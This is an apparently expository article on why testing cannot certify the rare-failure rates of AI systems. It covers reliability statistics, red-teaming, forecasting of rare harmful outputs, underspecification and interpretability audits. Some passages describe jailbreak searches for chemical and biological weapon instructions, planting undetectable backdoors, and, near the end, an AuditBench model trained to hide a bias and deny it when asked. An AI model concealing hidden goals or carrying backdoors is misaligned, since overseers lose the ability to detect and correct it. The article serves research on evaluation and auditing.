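Developers often produce large test sets by varying a smaller number of examples. Three million requests might come from 3,000 originals with a thousand rewordings each. If the system handles every rewording of an original the same way, the developer has in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in 1,000. Rewording does change some results, so the true bound will be somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million, but the developer can't calculate it from the size of the test set alone.

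The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs in the tests. If a failure happens only on a certain kind of request, and that kind is *r* times as common in use as in the tests, the bound on the failure's rate in use is about 3*r*/*n*. For example, if people trying to cheat the shop are a hundred times as common among its customers as in its tests, three million clean tests only show that the assistant is fooled by them less than once in 10,000 requests. There is no bound if the tests contain none of these people, or, for a failure that only one specific phrase triggers, if the tests don't contain that phrase.

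Attackers can also use a program to try a trick a million times. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement typical of the time, that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear if engineers tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

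They then examine two ways to reduce the amount of testing. The first is to fix bugs, plot the failure rate as it falls, and extend the trend. In one experiment they use, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

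The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people find the same things difficult, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Testing also can't show that the versions of a very reliable system are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which the versions fail together a thousand times as often as independent versions would, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

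Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that before testing, someone considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *m* uses are also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

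This is about one half when *m* = *n*, so a system that has worked for a certain time has roughly an even chance of working for as long again. A service with a billion conversations a week has about three million every half hour. After three million clean tests, it has roughly an even chance of getting through its first half hour without a failure.

Someone with good reason to trust the system before testing could be more confident. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that for extreme reliability, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that earlier trust, because a feasible amount of testing adds so little.

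### How much of this applies to a trained system

The formulas apply regardless of how the system was made, as long as the system stays fixed, its chance of failure is constant, and the tests represent actual use. A developer can meet the first condition by freezing the weights and the rest of the system.

Butler and Finelli's programs always give the same output for the same input and state, so only the inputs vary. A language model usually draws its words at random as well, so a tester who wants an overall failure rate should use a new request and a new random draw for each test. Sending one request a million times measures only the failure rate on that request.

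Testing is often faster for trained systems. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. For a system with one input a day and tests lasting a tenth of a second, they calculate 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. Chatbots are similar, since a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. The test suite for Jitskit's key-value stores collected up to 1.07 billion observations in one run. If all of these had been error-free and independent, they would have put the error rate below about one in 360 million for data like the test data.

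This advantage shrinks as the tasks get longer. A single agent would need nearly 1,400 years to complete three million tasks of four hours each. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 50 days, but somebody would still have to judge the results.

Many systems also don't need to be as reliable as aircraft. A shop that can tolerate one mishandled refund in 10,000 needs 30,000 tests without a failure, which is manageable. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify the reliability of safety-critical software in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

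The argument against assuming independence applies fully to AI systems, because developers often stack safeguards. Suppose a refund assistant approves one bad claim in 1,000, and a second model misses one in 1,000 when tested on a general collection of bad claims. If their failures were independent, one bad claim in a million would get through both. But the second model has to catch the particular claims that fooled the first, and it may accept the same forged receipts. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. The shop could avoid assuming independence by testing the two models as one system, but it would then need the full three million tests to support the one-in-a-million figure.

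When engineers cannot run enough tests to rule out a rare failure in ordinary software, they can reason about its design instead. They can do much less of this with a trained system, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test.

### Searching for failures on purpose

In *red-teaming*, a tester deliberately searches for failures, for instance by inventing trick requests or by having a program revise a prompt until the system misbehaves. This can find in an afternoon failures that millions of ordinary tests would miss, but it doesn't show how often the system fails in normal use, because the tester chose the inputs to cause failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and can also miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of prompt.

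Testers can estimate the failure rate from a search if they know how much the search favours some inputs over others. *Importance sampling* corrects for this bias by weighting each failure by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is for a large sum, and the shop suspects that these requests cause failures. It runs 10,000 tests, half of them with large requests. Each failure on a large request has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If ten large requests fail and no small ones do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002 / 10,000, or two failures per million requests. With ordinary sampling, the shop would need half a million requests on average to see one such failure.

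The estimate is least reliable for the part of the input range that the tester neglected. The 5,000 tests on small requests found no failures, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of tests needed if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are, but it can be badly misleading if the guess is wrong.

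It also needs probabilities that are often unknown, such as how likely a customer is to write a particular message. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by holding the query fixed and studying only the variation in the answers, whose probabilities can be computed from the model. The method samples from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more readily, then uses the weights to estimate how often the original model gives them. Its estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need only a twentieth to a tenth as many samples.

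Testing only one answer per query can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. One study gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%. The last two percentages are like pass@k for harm rather than failure rates, because a request counts even if 9,999 of its answers were refusals.

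Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, because it used 10,000 answers per request.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate what will happen over many queries from the worst results over a few. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have some chance of producing one, and they measure that chance, the *elicitation probability*. Their method has five steps:

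1. Draw a sample of *m* queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a specific bad answer from the model's output.
3. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let *S* be the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
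5. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

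Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the line implies that it will shrink by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, and the worst of 100,000 about 10<sup>−3.4</sup>, or one in 2,400. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing could therefore realistically occur in use.

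For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

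The forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Such errors matter less when both the forecast and the true value are tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a developer who wants to know whether to expect one failure or a thousand needs the right order of magnitude.

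Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

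The line is fitted to ten points, so a few unusual queries in the sample can change its slope. The method also assumes that the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the sample. If a failure comes from a completely different kind of query that isn't among the 1,000, the line can't predict it. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when people's queries change after release. Their longest forecasts cover about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, and a forecast for a billion queries would have to extend the line much further. Developers can at least make the sample realistic by taking it from past conversations with users.

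### Estimating from inside the network

Searching and sampling don't work if nobody can produce an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but anyone who understands the scrambling can estimate that code's probability, because all codes are about equally likely.

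Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, call the general task *low-probability estimation*. They tested methods for it on language models with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a given token would be the model's top choice when the input was a random string of tokens. They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once with ordinary sampling.

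One group of methods used importance sampling. Another, *activation extrapolation*, used the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. The main extrapolation method splits each recorded set of numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It is valid only if the two parts vary independently, which is not generally true. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

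That ranking depended on a correction. Some methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero, while the recombination method overestimated their probabilities.

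Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of the internal states come fairly close to producing the token, a tenth of those come closer still, and so on for seven stages, the probability is 0.1<sup>7</sup>, or one in 10 million. The method's estimates were more accurate overall but more scattered, with some far too low. The best method therefore depends on the use, and someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer the one that errs on the high side.

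The Alignment Research Center has since tried to estimate probabilities without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the inputs mathematically by their averages, how they vary together, and some finer details of their distribution, then calculate how each layer changes that description, through to the output. For networks with four hidden layers, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. That many runs would almost always miss an event that rare.

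These networks were untrained, with random weights. The accuracy guarantees don't cover trained networks, and in the tests the advantage over sampling shrank or disappeared as layers were added. Wu and colleagues hope to use such estimates directly in training, so that a network could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training. For now, no method of this kind can estimate the failure rate of a commercial chatbot.

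### Clean records and single failures

A developer who reports no harmful answers in 3,000 tests has shown that the rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use and the grader misses nothing. With a billion conversations a week, the system could still be giving nearly a million harmful answers a week. To judge such a report, readers need to know how many tests there were, where the inputs came from and what share of failures the grader catches.

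The opposite mistake is to infer a failure rate from a single failure. If one failure occurs in 1,000 random tests, the natural estimate is one in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. If the failure comes from red-teaming or from a screenshot that spread online, you can't estimate a rate at all. Thousands of other users may have had the same failure without reporting it, or it may have happened once in ten billion conversations. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to study causes, and calculate rates from them only when someone has recorded how much people used the system.

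Seeing a failure once proves that it can happen. If the failure could kill someone, a single occurrence can be reason enough to stop using the system until someone finds the cause.

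## Same test results, different internal mechanisms

Tests show how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Its behaviour under other conditions depends on its internal mechanism, and two systems with the same test results can have very different mechanisms.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early example, an electronic circuit from the University of Sussex meant to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson used a chip with cells that software can rewire, and restricted the circuit to a 10 × 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. A program created 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then bred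 50 new strings, favouring the high scorers and adding a few random changes, and repeated the process for 5,000 generations.

The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, although the circuit had no clock to time the tones with. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed them at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspects they influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

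During the 5,000 generations, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. He also expected the circuit to have trouble on other chips of the same type, but he only tested moving it to a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) later reported that circuits evolved to oscillate at a chosen frequency were sensitive to temperature and to the individual piece of silicon.

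Thompson's circuit responded sensibly to many tones that weren't used during its evolution. Its output stayed high for all tones above 4.5 kHz and low for all tones below 1.6 kHz. So a tester who tried more tones would have become more confident in the circuit without learning anything about its sensitivity to temperature.

A trained network's weights don't change with the surrounding temperature, and a copy on another computer gives almost the same outputs. But the network resembles Thompson's circuit in how it was produced. A search selected the circuit purely by its score, so the circuit could rely on anything that stayed constant during scoring. Training can produce the same kind of dependence in a network.

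### The argument, step by step

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A finite test constrains a system's behaviour only on the inputs tried.
2. Many different mechanisms would produce the same results on those inputs.
3. Some of those mechanisms behave differently on other inputs.
4. So equal scores do not show that two systems are equal.

Without further assumptions, many different decision rules can fit the same test results. Suppose a refund decision depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the request. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible requests, and the shop tests 2,000 of them. A rule could approve or refuse each of the other 1,046,576, so 2<sup>1,046,576</sup> different rules would pass every test.

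A test can support conclusions about inputs that nobody tried. By the rule of three, if two assistants both pass 2,000 requests drawn at random from real use at a shop, they are about equally good on average for that shop. A difference in their internal mechanisms could still matter for requests from elsewhere, and for requests too rare to affect the average. It can't matter for correctness if both systems pass tests that cover every possible input, which is feasible for a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers.

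Different mechanisms don't always lead to different behaviour. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list every time. A difference in mechanism matters in practice only if the systems behave differently on some realistic input.

Someone can also create such an input deliberately. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

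### Fifty copies of an image classifier

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give evidence that ordinary training produces these different mechanisms, which is the premise most open to doubt. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different systems that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

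One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with only two unknowns. β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/*D*.

If β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, the rate is also 0.2 (0.7 − 0.5). Both versions fit the data from the first weeks equally well, so which one the fitting finds depends on where the search starts. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

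To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover. These tests used distorted photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

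| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Very bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would score higher on distorted images.

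All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, though, and the drop from 76% to 20% is far larger than the differences between copies. Someone who needed the system to work on pixelated images would learn more from testing any one copy on them than from knowing how the other 49 differ. The seed made little difference to the score on very bright images and ObjectNet.

Systems with equal scores on a test can still give different answers to it. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images, although their accuracy was almost identical. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of the images.

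A larger classifier trained on much more data did better on every test, scoring 55.5% on pixelated images. Its copies' scores still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test.

### Shortcuts

A network can also score well by *shortcut learning*, relying on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what people want the network to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the spots that worried them, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer. The ink wouldn't be there if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

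Using the ink improves the score on that data, so every well-trained copy should learn to use it. Underspecification is a different problem, in which a copy can score well with or without the shortcut, and how much it relies on the shortcut depends on chance.

The researchers found this with BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave them 100 systems for working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person in a named profession, and the wording made the right answer clear. The researchers measured how much changing the pronoun's gender changed each system's answer, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some systems followed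 the stereotype much more closely than others with nearly the same score on the ordinary test.

### Whether training prefers simple mechanisms

Training doesn't choose at random among the rules that fit a test, so counting them all overstates the problem. Nearly all of the 2<sup>1,046,576</sup> refund rules are patternless lists of decisions that training is unlikely to produce. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments in which even untrained networks, with random weights, were biased towards simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Real data usually has a fairly simple structure too, so a preference for simple rules would explain why trained networks do so well on held-out examples. The title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares this preference to the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

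This is a good reason to treat a test score as some evidence of how a system will handle new inputs. However, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a preference for simplicity helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense, and probably does harm when the data are more random. The simplest rule can also be wrong, as with "ink means cancer", which is simpler than any accurate description of a melanoma.

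The 50 image classifiers are a more direct test of the reply. They had the same design and training procedure, so they should all have had the same preference for simplicity, yet they differed noticeably on pixelated images. The preference must therefore rule out a huge number of bad mechanisms but still leave several that fit.

### Directions through Manhattan

A model trained on driving directions might learn the street map, or it might learn patterns that usually produce the right turn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one language model on the shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Each training example was an origin and a destination followed by a list of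 compass directions.

On ordinary tests, nearly 100% of the shortest-route model's next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes it gave for new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

Checking only whether a program's next move is legal is a weak test, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its next move is legal in over 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column. A tester would have to look many moves ahead to notice the problem.

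The researchers therefore looked at longer sequences. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, a model that has learned the map should allow the same directions from there on. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes that each model produced. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route left no alternative, but the random-walk model's map still had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

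Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, a random legal turn had a set chance of replacing the model's own choice, and the model had to continue from there. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

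The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include one. Nearly a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

The random-walk model also had an incoherent map, but it handled detours almost perfectly even when they replaced half of its turns. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a model fragile. The shortest-route model had trained only on efficient routes, so a lack of practice at recovering from wrong turns may explain much of its failure on detours.

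*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models with more layers did substantially better on this benchmark. It also uses a modified test, so that trouble planning unusually long routes is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the model's map.

The 2024 study has a clearer example, using two models that played the board game Othello. One was trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. They performed similarly on existing tests, such as whether the next move was legal. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship model failed immediately, while the other continued to play almost perfectly legal games.

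### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

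*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should need little extra training to output the force. The researchers fine-tuned the network on that task, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve the distance at all. When a comparison model had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

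The five formulas aren't good evidence that the network had learned five laws, because a program looking for the best-fitting formula could easily return a different strange one for each sample if the network's force predictions were poor. The experiment does show that learning to predict orbits almost perfectly gave the network little help with a closely related task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to how the network was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given every step its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for two distant ones. Even after training, the network had only a rough internal map of where the tokens lay, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to work out a gravitational force.

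Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They report that the mechanism then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse and continued along it, like Kepler, but with only the most recent positions it represented forces, like Newton.

Their data were simpler, with a single planet and a sun that stayed still, but the result shows that this kind of network can learn a force-based mechanism. A network can predict an undisturbed orbit either by using forces or by fitting an ellipse to the planet's whole history. If a collision knocked the planet onto a new path, however, the ellipse-fitting network would still be using positions from the old one.

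### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have exactly the same output but differ inside. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its complete behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

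The researchers could also display each neuron's activity as a picture, which let them see how each network built up the image. The Picbreeder network was fairly orderly, but the trained one had what they call a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that a network handles one idea with several disconnected pieces, such as separate mechanisms for the two halves of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another, so changing a person's hair colour in an image might also change the leaves in the background.

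No test of the outputs could distinguish these two networks. The difference between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants the picture of the skull, but it does matter when somebody changes the weights. Kumar and colleagues found that varying the weights of the more orderly networks produced much better variations on the picture. They suggest that if a large model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, training that improves one might leave the other unchanged. Developers who fix a failure by further training would then have to test for it again in every setting where it might occur.

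These networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides evidence against it, from training networks of the kind used in language models on sequences produced by several separate processes. The networks represented the processes separately, even when they had enough room for one combined representation. This was also a controlled experiment with artificial data, so we don't yet know whether large commercial models are mostly orderly or mostly fractured.

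### What is known about large models

The most direct evidence would come from training a leading model many times with different seeds and comparing the results. This would be extremely expensive, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most models aren't available in versions with different seeds. Outside researchers mainly rely on a few open model families, such as Pythia, whose models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

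Results for small models are mixed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how versions of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model learn to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The versions' performance developed in very similar ways, but the components that mattered most were in different layers. The versions could still be using the same mechanism in different places, which would make no difference to a user. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four copies of a model had very similar large-scale structure.

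Larger models may differ less from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so their average agreement is less reassuring about unusual inputs.

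There is better evidence that a large model can do a task perfectly without a consistent grasp of it. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue lists that were worded differently but left the same seating arrangements possible, and checked whether it accepted the same further clues in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.21 out of 1, and seven other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All eight models are old, so these scores can't be applied to current ones, but the test could be repeated on any current model without access to its weights.

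Researchers have shown that small and medium-sized systems that perform equally well can still differ in important ways, and that some large models give inconsistent answers on tasks they appear to have mastered. They haven't shown how much two training runs of a leading model would differ, or how often such differences would affect users.

### Making use of disagreement

D'Amour and colleagues recommend directly testing every behaviour that a system needs but an ordinary held-out test doesn't guarantee. For example, a hospital that plans to buy a new eye camera should test its diagnostic network on images from that camera. In one of their case studies, the performance of ten copies of such a network varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

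This requires someone to think of the new camera. A developer who can afford several training runs can also find some useful test inputs by running all the copies on a large set of unlabelled inputs and looking for disagreements. At most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so disagreement reveals errors without an answer key. It also shows where the training data didn't determine what the system should do. People can then label those inputs and add them to the tests.

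Agreement among the copies is much weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. Fifty skin cancer networks trained on the inked photographs would probably all rely on the ink, and the developer could discover this only by examining their internals or testing them on photographs without ink.

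## Examining the system's internals

A *behavioural test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs. An *internal examination* also uses its weights, its training data, or the numbers it computes as it runs. In principle, an internal examination could reveal a problem that no behavioural test has exposed, such as a skin cancer network's reliance on surgical ink. In recent experiments on language models, internal examination has sometimes helped, but well-organised questioning has usually found more.

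### What an examiner can use

Searching the training data can reveal a possible source of a behaviour, but it can't show whether the system learned the behaviour from it. When one language model answered an English prompt in Russian, the suspected cause was a batch of faulty fine-tuning examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) lists this among published cases of debugging with internal tools.

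The weights determine everything the network does, but billions of numbers mean little to a reader. Comparing them with an earlier version's weights helps. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from those after it and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, to isolate what the fine-tuning added.

Most tools work on *activations*, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. At each layer, a language model has a list *h* of thousands of activations for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from *h* whether something is true of the input, for instance whether a statement is false:

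probability = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The examiner fits *w* and *b* to examples with known labels, so a probe can only look for something the examiner has already thought of. It may also detect information that is present in the network but plays no part in its decisions.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d<sub>i</sub>* and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

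*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, with most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* equal to zero.

Each direction is called a feature. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label, such as "legal documents". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another.

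Two newer tools produce sentences instead of features. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In a *natural-language autoencoder*, one network describes *h* in English and a second tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. The two networks are trained to make the rebuilt *h* as close as possible to the original.

*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. The examiner might take the average difference *v* between activations for honest and dishonest answers, then replace an activation *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs. If a larger α makes the model behave differently, the direction *v* affects its behaviour.

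### From activations to a claim

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and not to admit this when asked. An AI agent then audited the model to find out what was unusual about it, starting with a sparse autoencoder.

The audit software ran the model on 50 general questions, recorded its activations at layer 50, and listed the 50 most active features at each token. Another language model threw out the tokens whose features had no common theme, because these were probably noise. The remaining features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments.

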